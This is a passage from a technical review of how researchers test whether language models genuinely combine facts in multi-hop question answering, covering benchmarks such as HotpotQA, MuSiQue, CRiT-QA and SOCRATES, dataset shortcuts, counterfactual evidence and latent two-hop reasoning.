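A rule can therefore qualify even if its conclusion appears in the graph in only three of every ten cases. Some of the other seven conclusions may be true but missing from the graph, so confidence tends to understate how reliable a rule is. AMIE3 also applied a threshold of 0.4 to a second measure, which ignores cases where the graph has no information of the relevant kind about the subject. A rule that meets either threshold is still far from guaranteed to give a true conclusion.

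In the example of 139's brother, the graph lists 139 as the father of 14 and 205 as the uncle of 14. The rule derives that 205 is the brother of 139, but 205 could equally be a brother of 14's mother. Unless other triples rule this out, a careful reader would answer that the evidence doesn't settle the question, and BRINK would count that answer as a failure. Another rule derives that the budget of *Annie Hall* was in US dollars because the film comes from the United States, the United States contains New York, and the graph records New York's economic output in dollars. That is probably right, but film budgets are not always in the currency of the film's country.

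The builders deleted only triples that the original graph contained, so each hard answer is correct according to that graph. But a system cannot tell these cases from others in which the same rule gives a wrong answer.

Jwa and colleagues tested GPT-5 on CLUTRR, a set of generated family stories with questions about how two people are related. About 47% of the questions allow another reading if step-relatives or in-laws are possible. On a sample of 264 questions, GPT-5 answered 44.7% correctly when it could reply that the facts were insufficient or contradictory, and 89.0% when the prompt also included the dataset's own kinship rules. The first prompt didn't specify which inferences the test allowed, which probably explains much of GPT-5's apparent failure.

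To check that their questions were answerable, Zhou and colleagues gave GPT-3.5-Turbo and GPT-4o the remaining path and the rule, and the models found the deleted answer in 84% to 94% of cases. This shows that the models can apply a rule they are given, but not that the path alone is enough. A stricter version of BRINK could keep only the rules that hold by definition, such as the rule that if A is B's sibling, B is A's sibling, or give every system the rules in advance. A drop in accuracy would then be much better evidence of a failure to reason.

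### Replacing names with numbers

Zhou and colleagues also compared three ways of labelling entities on FB15k-237 and Wikidata5m: ordinary names, official identifiers such as "/m/02mjmr" for Barack Obama, and random numbers. All the systems scored higher with ordinary names, whether or not the graph was complete. Official identifiers were almost no better than random numbers, so the models apparently could not connect an identifier with facts they had memorised about the entity.

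Zhou and colleagues attribute the benefit of names to memory. Memory probably explains part of it, but a name also helps a system that remembers nothing about the entity. "Manhattan" looks like a place and "Penelope Wilton" like a person, while a number such as 1109 gives no hint of what it stands for. Numbers also make the search harder for G-Retriever, which selects triples by comparing their wording with the question. The drop in performance when numbers replace names is therefore a rough upper limit on the contribution of memory. Invented names of the right kind, such as a plausible name for a non-existent film company, would remove the help from memory but keep the other clues.

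Researchers can also remove names from the training text instead of the test. *Knowledgeless Language Models* (2026) trained models on text with anonymised names. On LAMA, a test of simple facts, a 3-billion-parameter model trained this way had a closed-book accuracy of 3.8%, compared with 40.3% for the same design trained on ordinary text. If such a model answers correctly when given a passage, it almost certainly used the passage. But this method works only for models trained this way, so it cannot show how a commercial model reached its answer.

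### Changing the facts

If the evidence contradicts what a model remembers, the model's answer shows which of the two it used. *CRiT-QA* (Yun, Kwon and Kim, 2026) applies this idea to MuSiQue, a set of two- to four-hop questions that records the intermediate answer at each step. In the paper's example, a model with no text to read was asked who founded the company that distributed the film *UHF*, and it correctly answered "Mike Medavoy".

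To change the facts behind such a question, a language model performs three tasks:

1. It turns the recorded steps into a chain of triples and replaces every answer in the chain with an invented one. The film might now have the distributor Velmar Pictures, whose founder is Oren Tasker. The question stays the same.
2. It rewrites the supporting passages to match the new chain.
3. It adds false trails, one for each hop. Each trail leaves the correct chain at a different point and leads to another invented entity of the same type. For example, one passage might name a company that financed *UHF*, and another might describe that company's history.

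Yun and colleagues told the models to answer only from the passages. The table gives exact-match scores for the two models they tested under all four conditions.

| Evidence | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Original passages with true facts | 59.1% | 35.0% |
| Rewritten passages with invented facts | 50.9% | 24.8% |
| Rewritten passages and false trails | 47.7% | 19.3% |
| None | 0% | 0% |

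The third figure for Gemini, 47.7%, is probably wrong. The main results list 44.3% for the same condition, with scores of 44.9%, 45.1% and 40.7% for two, three and four hops. An average of these three scores cannot exceed 45.1%, which is consistent with 44.3% but not 47.7%. If 50.9% is correct, the false trails lower Gemini's score by 6.6 points, about twice the 3.1 points that Yun and colleagues report.

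The other models also did worse on CRiT-QA than on MuSiQue. GPT-4o fell from 47.7% to 39.6%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 from 54.9% to 40.3%, and Gemini 2.5 Flash from 55.6% to 38.3%.

The score without evidence is zero, which shows that no model can recall the invented answers. The first drop, from 59.1% to 50.9%, has at least three possible explanations.

Memorized knowledge may have raised Gemini's score on the true facts. When it misread an original passage, it could still have named the founder of the film's distributor from memory, but it could not do so when the founder was the made-up Oren Tasker. If this is right, the lower score is the better measure of how well the model combines what it reads.

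The rewriting may also have introduced mistakes. Yun and colleagues report no human check of the new passages. If the rewriting had made a random 14% of the questions unanswerable, this alone would lower Gemini's score from 59.1% to 50.9%. It would account for only about 5 of the 10 points Qwen2.5-7B lost, however, so errors of this kind are unlikely to explain all of the losses. Subtler errors could lower scores more. If one sentence still names the real distributor, the passages contradict each other, and Jwa and colleagues found that open models lost 32% to 42% of their accuracy when a CLUTRR story contained a single contradictory fact.

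Models may fail to use a premise that contradicts what they have learned. Yamin, Ghosal and Wilder (2025), in *Can LLMs Reconcile Knowledge Conflicts in Counterfactual Reasoning?*, gave GPT-4o and GPT-5 a premise and asked whether one event causes another. Guessing would score 50%. When the premise agreed with common knowledge, the models scored 90% or more. When it added something new, they scored 60% to 75%. For example, one premise was that heavy rain makes a boy called Timmy eat vegetables, and the question was whether heavy rain improves his health. When the premise contradicted common knowledge, the models scored close to 50%.

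Yamin and colleagues suspect that part of the cause is later training, in which companies reward models for being factual. Fine-tuning GPT-4o on 160 examples raised its score to about 90% for new premises but helped only slightly with contradictory ones. Some of their questions are debatable. One is whether heavy rain promotes the growth of cacti, given the premise that it makes deserts expand. A sensible person could answer either way, so the scores near 50% may exaggerate the problem. The task also requires the model to combine the false premise with its own knowledge, whereas CRiT-QA supplies every fact the model needs.

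The wrong answers could help separate these explanations. If Gemini often answered "Mike Medavoy" after reading that the founder was Oren Tasker, it was using memory or rejecting the passage. If it named someone from a false trail, it followed the wrong path. Yun and colleagues do not report how many errors were of each kind. Another useful comparison would also replace *UHF* with an invented film. Nothing in the passages would then contradict what the model learned in training, so any improvement over CRiT-QA would measure how much the model's tendency to reject false facts lowers its score.

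A tester who wants to study conflicts between a model's memory and the text it is given should first check that the model knows the answer. *Evaluating RAG Reliability under Clean, Misleading, and Mixed Retrieval* (2026) asked GPT-4o and a smaller Llama model each question without any documents. It then used only the questions they had answered correctly to examine whether misleading text overrode memory. Without this step, a model that doesn't know the answer looks like one that readily accepts new evidence.

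The second drop, after the false trails were added, shows that adding plausible passages misleads models. It does not isolate the effect of the number of hops, since a four-hop question comes with more false trails than a two-hop question. The false trails also use different relations from the correct chain, so a model may still find the answer without following the chain, by looking for the one passage that mentions a founder.

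### Using facts newer than the model

A model cannot remember a fact that did not exist when its training data ended. In *How Much Reasoning Do Retrieval-Augmented Models Add beyond LLMs?*, Lin, Zhang and colleagues (2026) show how much this cutoff matters. They asked three models the same film and sports questions from a March 2024 benchmark, without giving them any evidence.

| Model | Training data ends | Films: all questions | Films: fast-changing facts | Sports: all questions | Sports: fast-changing facts |
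|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-72B | June 2023 | 24.4% | 5.4% | 16.2% | 3.8% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | October 2023 | 34.3% | 15.6% | 23.8% | 11.6% |
| Qwen3-32B | mid-2024 | 43.9% | 22.3% | 32.7% | 27.4% |

For example, the two older models answered that Denis Villeneuve's latest film was *Dune*, while Qwen3-32B correctly named *Dune: Part Two*. Someone who compared a 2023 system with a 2024 system on these questions could easily mistake newer training data for better reasoning.

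Lin and colleagues argue that general improvement cannot explain the rise, because Qwen3-32B's rating on LMArena, where people compare two models' answers, is only 6.7% higher than Qwen2-72B's. But percentage differences in these ratings mean little. Under the usual rating formula, the 84-point gap implies that people would prefer the newer model's answer about 62% of the time, a noticeable improvement. The much steeper rise on fast-changing facts is better evidence that the dates matter.

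Lin and colleagues' own benchmark, HybridRAG-Bench, uses scientific papers from a period that the tester chooses. A language model extracts a knowledge graph from the papers, a program picks paths through it, and a language model writes a question for each path. A check then removes questions that cannot be answered from the graph and papers. Lin and colleagues made 2,869 questions about artificial intelligence, governance and bioinformatics. Three people reviewed 100 questions from each field and judged 92% of the answers correct.

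Models given no evidence still scored between about 20% and 44%, depending on the model, the field and the prompt. One reason is that some questions are easy to answer without the papers. About 12% are "counterfactual" questions, which ask how a result would change if, for example, the method had been different. The gold answers to these are cautious, so a sensible general reply probably passes. On the governance questions, Qwen2.5-72B scored 39.0% overall when it wrote out its reasoning, but 91.9% on the counterfactual ones. Without those questions, its score would be 27.5%.

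Another likely reason is that new papers contain many old facts. A paper from 2026 may explain how a well-known algorithm from 2017 works, and a question about that algorithm passes the date filter. Lin and colleagues assume that all the facts are newer than the models' training data, but they do not give the dates of the papers they used. A tester can check whether a fact is old by searching for it in older documents, or can keep only the questions that several recent models fail closed-book, though such filtering has drawbacks.

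Even when the facts are new, an outdated answer can come from the search results rather than the model's memory. *Retrieved but Not Read* (2026) tested open models on facts that change, such as sports results. When the models relied only on the short extracts in search results, 20.2% of their sports answers were out of date, compared with one of 48 when they cited a page they had opened. The old answer may have been in the extracts, so a tester should check them before attributing the error to the model's memory.

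If facts are new to a model and it answers correctly only when given evidence, the evidence must have supplied those facts. *Knowledge-Graph Grounding Helps LLMs Only for Out-of-Training Knowledge* (2026) found that, on clinical questions, a graph added almost nothing to the scores of models from GPT-4.1-nano to GPT-5.2 when the facts were in the training data, but added 72 to 77 points when they were not.

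But a program with no language model, which only looked up the answers in the same graph, got all of these questions right. The gain of more than 70 points therefore came from access to the facts and required no reasoning by the model. Questions about new facts test composition only if they need more than one fact. On the regular multi-hop questions in HybridRAG-Bench, Qwen2.5-72B scored 18% to 26% when it wrote out its reasoning without evidence. It scored 55% to 66% with EvoReasoner, an earlier system that four of the benchmark's authors helped develop. This comparison should also include a simple lookup program, to show how many of those questions a system can answer by finding a single triple.

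## Questions that can be answered in one step

Invented names and new facts stop a model from answering from memory, but it can still answer without using both of the facts a question depends on. Yun and colleagues describe a language model that was asked which county Mark Dismore's birthplace is in. A passage described Greenfield as the county seat of Hancock County, Indiana, and the model correctly answered "Hancock County". But when asked where Dismore was born, it replied that the question was unanswerable.

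The model had the second fact, that Greenfield is in Hancock County, but not the first, that Dismore was born in Greenfield. It most likely picked the only county in the passage, a sensible guess because reading tests usually include the answer in the text. But it would presumably have given the same answer about anyone else's birthplace.

### How a question loses a hop

Many of the best-studied cases come from HotpotQA, which supplies each question with two paragraphs that it is meant to require and eight distractors. One question asks for the former name of the animal that a certain nature reserve protects. The first of the two paragraphs identifies the animal as the bonobo, and the second gives its former name, "pygmy chimpanzee". But as *Compositional Questions Do Not Necessitate Multi-hop Reasoning* points out, only one of the ten paragraphs is about an animal, so a reader can find the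 answer there without using the paragraph about the reserve.

Shared wording can also let a model answer a multi-hop question in one step. *Understanding Dataset Design Choices for Multi-hop Reasoning* (Chen and Durrett, 2019) discusses a question about the city where the Oberoi family's hotel company has its head office. The model is meant to link the family to the Oberoi Group, and then the group to Delhi. However, one sentence describes the Oberoi Group as "a hotel company with its head office in Delhi", which repeats so much of the question that a model can find the sentence by matching words.

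Sometimes the second hop has only one plausible answer, whatever the answer to the first. *MuSiQue* (Trivedi, Balasubramanian and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a question about the famous satirical novel by the author of *Armageddon in Retrospect*. The author is Kurt Vonnegut, but a model can answer without identifying him, because the paragraphs mention only one person best known for a satirical novel. If the question asked only for the author's best-known novel, and the paragraphs covered several novelists, the model would have to identify Vonnegut first.

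Better distractors could fix all three questions, but not a question that contains more information than it needs. One HotpotQA question asks who founded the company Kaiser Ventures and adds that the founder became known as the father of modern American shipbuilding. The company has one founder, so the description is redundant. Mintaka's question about the quarterback of the team that won Super Bowl 50 can have a similar problem. An article about the game may well name Peyton Manning as the winning quarterback, and a system that retrieves it can skip identifying the Denver Broncos.

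To find out how common these problems are, Min and colleagues sorted 100 HotpotQA questions that were supposed to involve a bridge entity:

| What they found | Questions |
|---|---|
| The question needs both paragraphs | 27 |
| Weak distractors make one paragraph enough | 35 |
| Redundant information makes one paragraph enough | 26 |
| The question asks for a single fact anyway | 8 |
| The gold answer is wrong or ambiguous | 4 |

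### Models that can only take one step

The same paper tested how well a system could do without combining paragraphs. The system used BERT, an early language model from Google, to read each paragraph separately alongside the question. For each paragraph, BERT produced an answer and an estimate of how likely the paragraph was to contain no answer. The system then chose the answer from the paragraph with the lowest estimate. Its F1 was 67.1%, compared with 69.8% for the best published system at the time.

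The system still scored 52.1% when the researchers cut each question to five words, starting from the question word ("What is the former name"). People also did well with only one of the two correct paragraphs. On 200 bridge questions, one group scored 87.4% with all ten paragraphs, and another scored 82.1% with one of the correct paragraphs removed.

Chen and Durrett restricted their model further, to one sentence at a time. It found a sentence containing the answer for 57.2% of HotpotQA questions, compared with 5.4% for random choice. This is easier than answering the question, since the right sentence may contain several possible answers. On SQuAD, a dataset of mostly single-hop questions, the same model found the right sentence 88.0% of the time, so the search was harder on HotpotQA.

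They also turned HotpotQA into a multiple-choice test with ten options. A model that saw only the question and the options scored 68.0%, two points below a model that also read the paragraphs in a similar test. The wrong options were random entities from the text, and many were probably the wrong type of answer for the question. Choosing the options more carefully would help, but a question that names its own candidates, as comparison questions do, always reveals something about the answer.

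These experiments show that a system can answer many of the questions in one step, but not how any other system answered them. A model that reads all ten paragraphs may still identify the Oberoi Group first and then Delhi, even though a shorter route exists.

### Measuring disconnected reasoning

In their 2020 paper on disconnected reasoning, Trivedi and colleagues devised a test that works on any model. For a question that needs two paragraphs, it goes as follows:

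1. Remove the first necessary paragraph and ask the question.
2. Put it back, remove the second one, and ask again.
3. Keep whichever of the two answers the model was more confident about.

The model never sees both necessary paragraphs together, so it cannot connect them. If *s*(*q*) is its ordinary score on question *q* and *d*(*q*) is its score on this test, then

score available without connecting the paragraphs = average of min(*s*(*q*), *d*(*q*)).

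Trivedi and colleagues attribute the rest of the ordinary score to combining facts. For XLNet, a language model from 2019, this was only 17.5 points out of an F1 of 71.9% on HotpotQA. A much simpler model from 2018 scored roughly as many points this way, so most of the apparent progress between the two came from better disconnected reasoning.

For longer questions, the test uses every possible split of the necessary paragraphs into two groups. There are 2^(*k*−1) − 1 splits for *k* paragraphs, so a film comparison in 2WikiMultiHopQA, which needs four paragraphs, has seven splits. If the model succeeds on any one of them, it counts as able to answer the question without connecting all the paragraphs.

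The 17.5 points are probably an underestimate, because a model that can answer from one paragraph may still connect the two when given both. A model may also already know the missing fact, and Trivedi and colleagues acknowledge that their test unfairly penalises a model that combines such a fact with the one it reads. This mattered little for XLNet but would matter a great deal for current models, which answer most 2WikiMultiHopQA questions closed-book. Anyone using the method today should therefore replace the names first.

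Trivedi and colleagues also changed the task to make it harder to solve by disconnected reasoning. Each question appears three times, once with both necessary paragraphs and twice with one missing. The model has to judge each time whether the evidence is sufficient, and it gets credit for its answer only if all three judgments are right. A model that answers "Hancock County" with no evidence of where Dismore was born would get no credit. XLNet trained to use disconnected reasoning reached an F1 of 40.7% on the changed task, down from 59.8% on the original.

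### What the filter in 2WikiMultiHopQA secures

Ho and colleagues state that their dataset, 2WikiMultiHopQA, ensures that multi-hop reasoning is required. Besides their checks on the paragraphs, they cite a test in which a single-hop BERT model scored an F1 of 55.9% on 2WikiMultiHopQA and 64.6% on HotpotQA. They conclude that many of their questions need more than one hop, which is a weaker claim than the first. A score of 55.9% is also still high for a model that cannot combine paragraphs.

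Another of their results, however, suggests that before any filtering, 2WikiMultiHopQA was easier to answer in one hop than HotpotQA. To divide the questions into training and test sets, Ho and colleagues ran a single-hop model on the whole dataset using five-fold cross-validation, training on four fifths of the questions and testing on the remaining fifth until every question had been in a test. The average F1 was 86.7%. The lower figure of 55.9% probably comes from questions left after the filter, though they don't state which part of the dataset they used.

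The single-hop model solved 154,878 of the 192,606 questions, or 80%. Ho and colleagues put all of these in the training set and divided the other 37,728 equally among the training, development and test sets. A single-hop model has therefore failed at least once on every development and test question.

That is useful, but other one-step models may still succeed. In *MuSiQue*, Trivedi and colleagues trained several deliberately restricted models on 20,000 questions from each of three datasets and tested them on the development questions. The 2WikiMultiHopQA development questions had passed the filter. The table gives the models' F1 scores.

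| What the model could use | HotpotQA | 2WikiMultiHopQA | MuSiQue |
|---|---|---|---|
| The question and one paragraph of its choice | 64.8% | 60.1% | 32.0% |
| All the paragraphs, but not the question | 18.4% | 50.1% | 3.4% |
| The question, but no paragraphs | 19.6% | 27.0% | 4.6% |

The best unrestricted model in the same comparison scored 79.8% on 2WikiMultiHopQA, so a single paragraph was enough for about three quarters of that score. A model that never saw the question still scored 50.1% and identified the necessary paragraphs with an F1 of 92.0%. It could probably do this because the necessary paragraphs refer to each other, as when the one on La La Land mentions Summit Entertainment, while the distractors usually do not. Once a model has found two films and their two directors, the templates can produce few questions about them.

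These models had learned the dataset's patterns from 20,000 examples, which a general-purpose language model may not have done, but their scores are still a useful comparison. On the same development set, Yun and colleagues measured an F1 of 50.7% for Qwen2.5-7B, 62.1% for GPT-3.5-Turbo and 82.9% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. An F1 of about 60% is therefore no evidence that a model combines facts. Gemini's score is harder to explain by single-paragraph reading alone, although some other shortcut might account for part of the difference.

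The filter does not remove two-option questions or faulty ones either. The questions that the single-hop model solved make up 92% of the training set, so a system trained on this set can learn to answer most of its examples in one step.

MuSiQue applied a stricter filter. It deleted the name of the bridge entity from the second question of each pair and checked whether a model could still answer the question from the paragraphs. In the La La Land example, the model would be asked "Who founded ___?" If it can answer, the first hop is unnecessary. Of the second questions, 26.5% passed this filter. Without it and a similar check on the first question, the one-paragraph model would have scored 59.2% on MuSiQue instead of 32.0%.

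They also kept single-hop questions, answers and paragraphs from appearing in both the training and the test data. When they split the questions at random instead, the one-paragraph model scored 85.1%. Random splitting may also have contributed to the 86.7% score in Ho and colleagues' cross-validation, since the same people and films could appear in both sets.

A shortcut is more likely to beat following every hop when a question has more hops. Suppose a model gets each hop right with probability *p*, and can answer the last hop without the earlier ones with probability *r*. Following all *k* hops succeeds with probability *p*^*k*, so the shortcut is better whenever *r* > *p*^*k*. If *p* is 0.9, the full route succeeds 81% of the time with two hops but only 66% with four. A score that does not fall as hops are added is therefore a reason to look for shortcuts. On MuSiQue, a system that explicitly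 answered one hop at a time scored 57.9%, 47.9% and 28.1% on questions with two, three and four hops, while a model that answered directly scored about 42% on all three.

### Asking for the evidence triples

To address this, Ho and colleagues require the model to produce the evidence triples as well as the answer. Their baseline produced exactly the right set of triples for 1.07% of the test questions. On a separate sample of 100 questions, it got none exactly right, while graduate students averaged 57.7%. The students' score is low mainly because they sometimes used different names from those in Wikidata. The alias file released later should reduce these mismatches.

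On inference questions, such as the one about the Earl of Exeter's grandfather, the baseline gave exactly the right answer 41.1% of the time, but its triples had an F1 of only 2.9%. This could mean that the model took shortcuts, but it may simply have been bad at writing triples. Separate parts of the model produced the triples and the answers. The model also had to predict relations from questions that didn't always name them, such as "father" in a question about a grandfather.

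Later systems do much better. NA-Reviewer's joint exact match is 52.8%, so its triples were exactly right for at least that share of questions. Requiring triples stops a model from getting full credit for the answer alone. But a model can find the two triples independently, just as it can find the two paragraphs without seeing the question, so a correct set does not prove that it used one fact to look up the other.

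### Asking about each hop separately

Yun and colleagues exposed the problem with the Mark Dismore answer by asking about his birthplace. Tang, Ng and Tung (2020) applied the same approach systematically to 1,000 HotpotQA questions, to find out whether systems that answer multi-hop questions can also answer the simpler questions they contain. A program split each question in two, and people checked and corrected the results. Tang and colleagues then tested three systems built for HotpotQA.

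A system was asked in what year Guns N' Roses performed a promo for a film starring Arnold Schwarzenegger as a former New York detective, and it correctly answered "1999". When asked for the film, it named *True Lies* instead of *End of Days*, so it had probably found the year near the band's name.

When the systems answered a question correctly, they still got at least one of its two sub-questions wrong 50–60% of the time by exact match, and 38–49% of the time under a looser rule that accepted close matches. In *Seemingly Plausible Distractors in Multi-Hop Reasoning*, Bhuiya, Schlegel and Winkler (2024) repeated the test with Llama-2-13B, a general language model that saw only a few examples in its prompt. The table compares Llama-2-13B's results with the systems' results under the looser rule.

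| | Three systems built for HotpotQA | Llama-2-13B |
|---|---|---|
| Of the full questions answered correctly, share with a wrong sub-question | 38–49% | 21% |
| Of the questions with both sub-questions right, share with a wrong final answer | 8–10% | 38% |

The language model relied less on shortcuts, but it was much more likely to get both facts right and fail to combine them. The overall score does not separate these two weaknesses. Part of the difference may arise because the older systems were trained on many HotpotQA questions and could have learned from them both to combine facts and to take shortcuts. The scoring rules also differ slightly.

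A system can get a sub-question wrong without having used a shortcut on the full question. It may handle short questions badly because it trained mostly on long ones, and one of the three systems scored 11 points lower on the second sub-questions than on the full ones. It is worth trying more than one wording before drawing a conclusion. This is easy in 2WikiMultiHopQA, because a program can turn each evidence triple into a question, such as "Who was the father of the 7th Earl of Exeter?"

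### Adding false trails

If a shortcut works because only one candidate fits, a tester can supply more candidates. Bhuiya and colleagues did this by altering a detail in a HotpotQA question and writing passages that answer the altered version. One question asks how many people can sit in the arena where the Lewiston Maineiacs, an ice hockey team, played their home games. Changing "home" to "playoff" gave two fake passages:

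- The first places the team's playoff games at the Maple Leaf Arena.
- The second gives that arena's capacity as 4,500.

The question stays the same, and the fake passages replace ordinary distractors, so the model still reads ten paragraphs. The table gives F1 before and after the change. The scores before the change differ between the two columns because they come from different sets of questions.

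| Model | Two fake passages | Four fake passages |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-13B | 47.6% → 36.5% | 40.9% → 26.1% |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 67.9% → 50.1% | 68.7% → 43.4% |
| Llama-2-70B | 66.1% → 53.9% | 72.7% → 51.3% |
| GPT-3.5 | 76.6% → 56.0% | 78.5% → 43.1% |
| GPT-4 (250 questions) | 87.1% → 79.9% | 91.1% → 77.0% |

The three open models' F1 stayed the same or rose slightly under an earlier method, which adds passages that resemble the question but do not form a trail. Language models therefore seem less easily misled by words shared with the question than the systems of 2019 were. Two fake passages that formed a complete trail hurt the open models' performance more than two unconnected ones, but this was not true of GPT-3.5.

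A model that answers "4,500" has taken two hops, finding an arena and then looking up its capacity, but has missed the word "home". These drops therefore don't measure the share of answers that came from shortcuts. The scores after the drops are more informative. Four connected passages create two false answers, so a model choosing at random among the three candidates would be right about a third of the time. GPT-4's 77.0% is far above that, so it must usually have used more than the type of answer.

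Some of the drop may also come from the questions themselves. The researchers inspected 232 examples and discarded 13 whose passages contradicted the correct ones. They then gave five people 49 other questions, each with only the relevant sentences and four or five possible answers. At least one of the five was right on 95.9% of the questions, so nearly all were answerable. But the participants averaged only 70.6%, so the paper's claim that people had no difficulty is too strong. The study also had no comparison group that answered questions without the false trails.

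Yun and colleagues tested newer models on CRiT-QA, where false trails lowered Gemini 2.5 Pro's score by 3 to 7 points. GPT-4 lost more when given four fake passages, though the questions and scoring differ. According to Pan and colleagues, Guo and colleagues (2025) found that pretrained models facing distractors tend to guess based on surface plausibility. After further training, the models began to retrieve the intermediate entity and use it for the next step.

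A model can also learn to resist distractors without learning to combine information. When Min and colleagues chose distractors that specifically fooled their one-paragraph BERT model, its F1 fell from 67.1% to 46.8%. After training on similar distractors, it recovered to 60.1%, although it still read only one paragraph at a time. Anyone who publishes a set of distractors should therefore expect to need new ones, and should test the set on a retrained one-paragraph model before using it to evaluate other models.

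## Combining facts without writing out the steps

A model with no paragraphs to read must answer from memory, so it cannot pick out the only founder or the only county in the text. A tester can also forbid it to write anything before the answer. When asked who founded the company that distributed La La Land, it must then reply "Bernd Eichinger" without first writing "Summit Entertainment". If the model knows both facts but has no stored link between the film and the founder, it can succeed only by combining the facts internally or by a lucky guess. In 2024, leading models could combine facts this way for some kinds of question and almost never for others. Newer models are much better at it, but still less reliable than when they write out the steps.

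As before, the tester checks that the model knows each fact separately and then asks the combined question, but now accepts only an immediate answer. This is hard to enforce because chat models tend to write out their steps unprompted. Yang, Kassner and colleagues therefore turned the question into a sentence with a blank to fill in and told the models not to write out their reasoning. They also excluded any response that stated the intermediate answer or listed several candidates. With newer models, the tester also has to switch off hidden reasoning and check that the model used no reasoning tokens.

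### The compositionality gap

In 2022, Press and colleagues gave GPT-3 models two-hop questions about celebrities and other encyclopedic facts. The models often answered both single questions correctly but got the combined one wrong. Press and colleagues called this shortfall the compositionality gap. Khandelwal and Pavlick, who found it again in newer models, define it as

gap = (questions with both single facts right and the combined answer wrong) / (all questions).

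If a model gets some of the individual facts wrong, the gap is larger as a share of the questions for which the model gets both facts right than as a share of all questions, so a published gap is hard to interpret without its denominator.

*Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) tested three small models on 20 two-hop chains, such as Eiffel Tower → France → Paris.

| Model | First fact right | Second fact right | Combined question right | Gap |
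|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 20 | 20 | 12 | 8/20 = 40% |
| Gemma-3-1B | 20 | 20 | 11 | 9/20 = 45% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 19 | 20 | 12 | 35% or 40% |

Llama's gap depends on whether it got the combined question right in the one case where it did not get the first fact right. With only 20 questions, chance could move any of these figures by about 20 points. Rewording the questions also raised Qwen's score from 12 to 14, which lowers its gap to 30%. Gemma got 11 right with each phrasing but only 9 right with both, so four of its 20 answers changed between right and wrong.

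The models' typical mistake was to answer with the bridge entity, for example "Denmark" when asked for the capital of Hamlet's country. In those cases the model seems to have completed only the first hop.

A gap can also appear in a model that combines facts perfectly. *Composition Collapse* (2026) objects that one correct answer to a single question does not prove that the model reliably recalls the fact. If a model recalls any given fact on 90% of attempts and always combines what it recalls, it will still miss 19% (1 − 0.9²) of the combined questions for which it has just answered both single questions correctly. To avoid this, a tester can ask each single question several times and keep only the facts that the model gets right every time.

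*Composition Collapse* applies stricter checks of this kind and still finds cases where the model consistently gets both parts right but fails to combine them. Training on questions with a given number of steps removed most of these failures for questions of that length, but helped only a little on questions with slightly more or fewer steps. This suggests the models learned a routine for one length of question more than a general ability to chain facts.

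### SOCRATES and its filter

A correct answer to a combined question can also mislead, because the model may have stored a direct link between the subject of the question and the answer, such as the Eiffel Tower and Paris. Yang, Kassner and colleagues checked how common this problem was in the celebrity dataset that Press and colleagues had used. They searched Dolma, a large public collection of training text, for documents that mention both the person in the question and the answer. They found such documents for 7,415 of the 8,693 questions, or 85%. The share was 100% for questions about the capital of the celebrity's country, but only 21% for questions about that country's name in Urdu.

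A model may not have learned the link from one shared document, so the 85% is the share of questions that could be answered by a shortcut. The share that any model actually answered that way may be much smaller.

To close off these shortcuts, Yang, Kassner and colleagues built a new dataset called SOCRATES:

1. They took pairs of well-known facts from Wikidata that share a bridge entity, and chose combinations that people rarely write about. One example is the winner of the Nobel Prize in Literature in the year a particular person was born. This gave about 100,000 test cases.
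2. They searched 4.8 billion documents from six public collections. If any name for the entity in the question appeared in the same document as any name for the answer, they dropped the case. This left 7,232.
3. For each model, they also asked the question with the specific entity removed. For example, they asked which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year of a person's birth, without saying who the person was. If the model got both this version and the full question right, they excluded the case as a possible guess.

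The public documents stand in for the models' training data, which most companies keep secret. Yang, Kassner and colleagues also searched the web with Google as a check, and the strongest results held up.

They tested 41 models and measured latent composability, the share of combined questions that a model answers correctly when it knows both facts. These are the results for the two best models:

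| Bridge entity | Share of the dataset | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|
| A country | 2% | 84.5% | 82.6% |
| A year | 96% | 5.7% | 6.7% |
| Any, including cities and universities | 100% | 7.6% | 8.4% |

The overall scores are low because nearly all the questions have a year as the bridge. 62% of the questions in the dataset are about who won a prize, such as the Nobel Prize in Literature, in the year someone was born. The same models would have averaged much higher on a dataset with more questions that have a country as the bridge. However, the country result is based on at most 166 questions, 101 of which are about the national anthem of the country where a university is located.

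Yang, Kassner and colleagues suspect that countries are easier because facts about a country often appear together, or already combined, in training data. People rarely write about, for example, who won the Nobel Prize in the year an actor was born.

They also built a comparison dataset with nearly the same mix of relations but none of the filters. Average composability was about three times as high on it, which they attribute to shortcuts. Shortcuts are probably the main reason, but the filters also remove the most famous people, because their names appear alongside so many other things. The remaining facts may be harder to recall in an unusual context, even if the model can state each one when asked directly.

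Despite the low scores, models may sometimes combine facts internally. OLMo 7B is a small model whose developers published all of its training text in order, so the researchers could confirm that the question's entity and the answer never appeared in the same training sequence. At some point in training, OLMo had learned both facts in 110 cases where guessing was unlikely, and it answered the combined question correctly in 13 of them. In 12 of those 13, it learned the single facts before the combination.

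### Training models on invented facts

Searching billions of documents can never rule out every shortcut. In *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024) avoided this problem by training models on invented facts. For example, a character called Russ is married to Hay, and Hay was born in a city called Showing. The combined question is where Russ's spouse was born.

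The researchers invented 693 such chains. For 450 of them, the training data included the two single facts and the combined question, with and without written steps, so that the model could learn how to combine facts. For the other 243, it included only the single facts, each in 30 wordings and in separate documents. The researchers then asked the model the combined questions for these 243 chains.

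All four models, including GPT-4o and Llama 3 8B, had learned the individual facts. They did well on the combined questions when they could write out the steps, but no better than chance when they had to answer immediately.

Llama 3 8B did answer some of the combined questions without written steps when the two facts appeared together, either in the same training document or in a prompt that listed them among ten unrelated pairs. When the facts shared a training document, the model may have learned a direct link from Russ to Showing, because both names appeared in one text. The result with the prompt is better evidence of composition, because the model had never seen the names before.

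In the last experiment, only the first fact was invented. Llama 3 8B learned, for example, that Nadia Hassan-Virtanen's favourite programming language is Scala, and it already knew who created Scala. Across 17 sets of invented facts, it recalled the invented fact more than 99% of the time and the real one about 65%. It answered about 20% of the combined questions without writing out the steps. If it succeeded only when it knew the real fact, it combined roughly three in ten of the pairs it knew (0.20/0.65).

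Balesni and colleagues call this definitive evidence of latent reasoning. In one of their examples, a woman with the Finnish surname Virtanen was born in Finland, so models may have guessed a few answers from the names. But nothing about her name suggests Scala or its creator, and the conclusion that models can sometimes combine facts internally seems sound.

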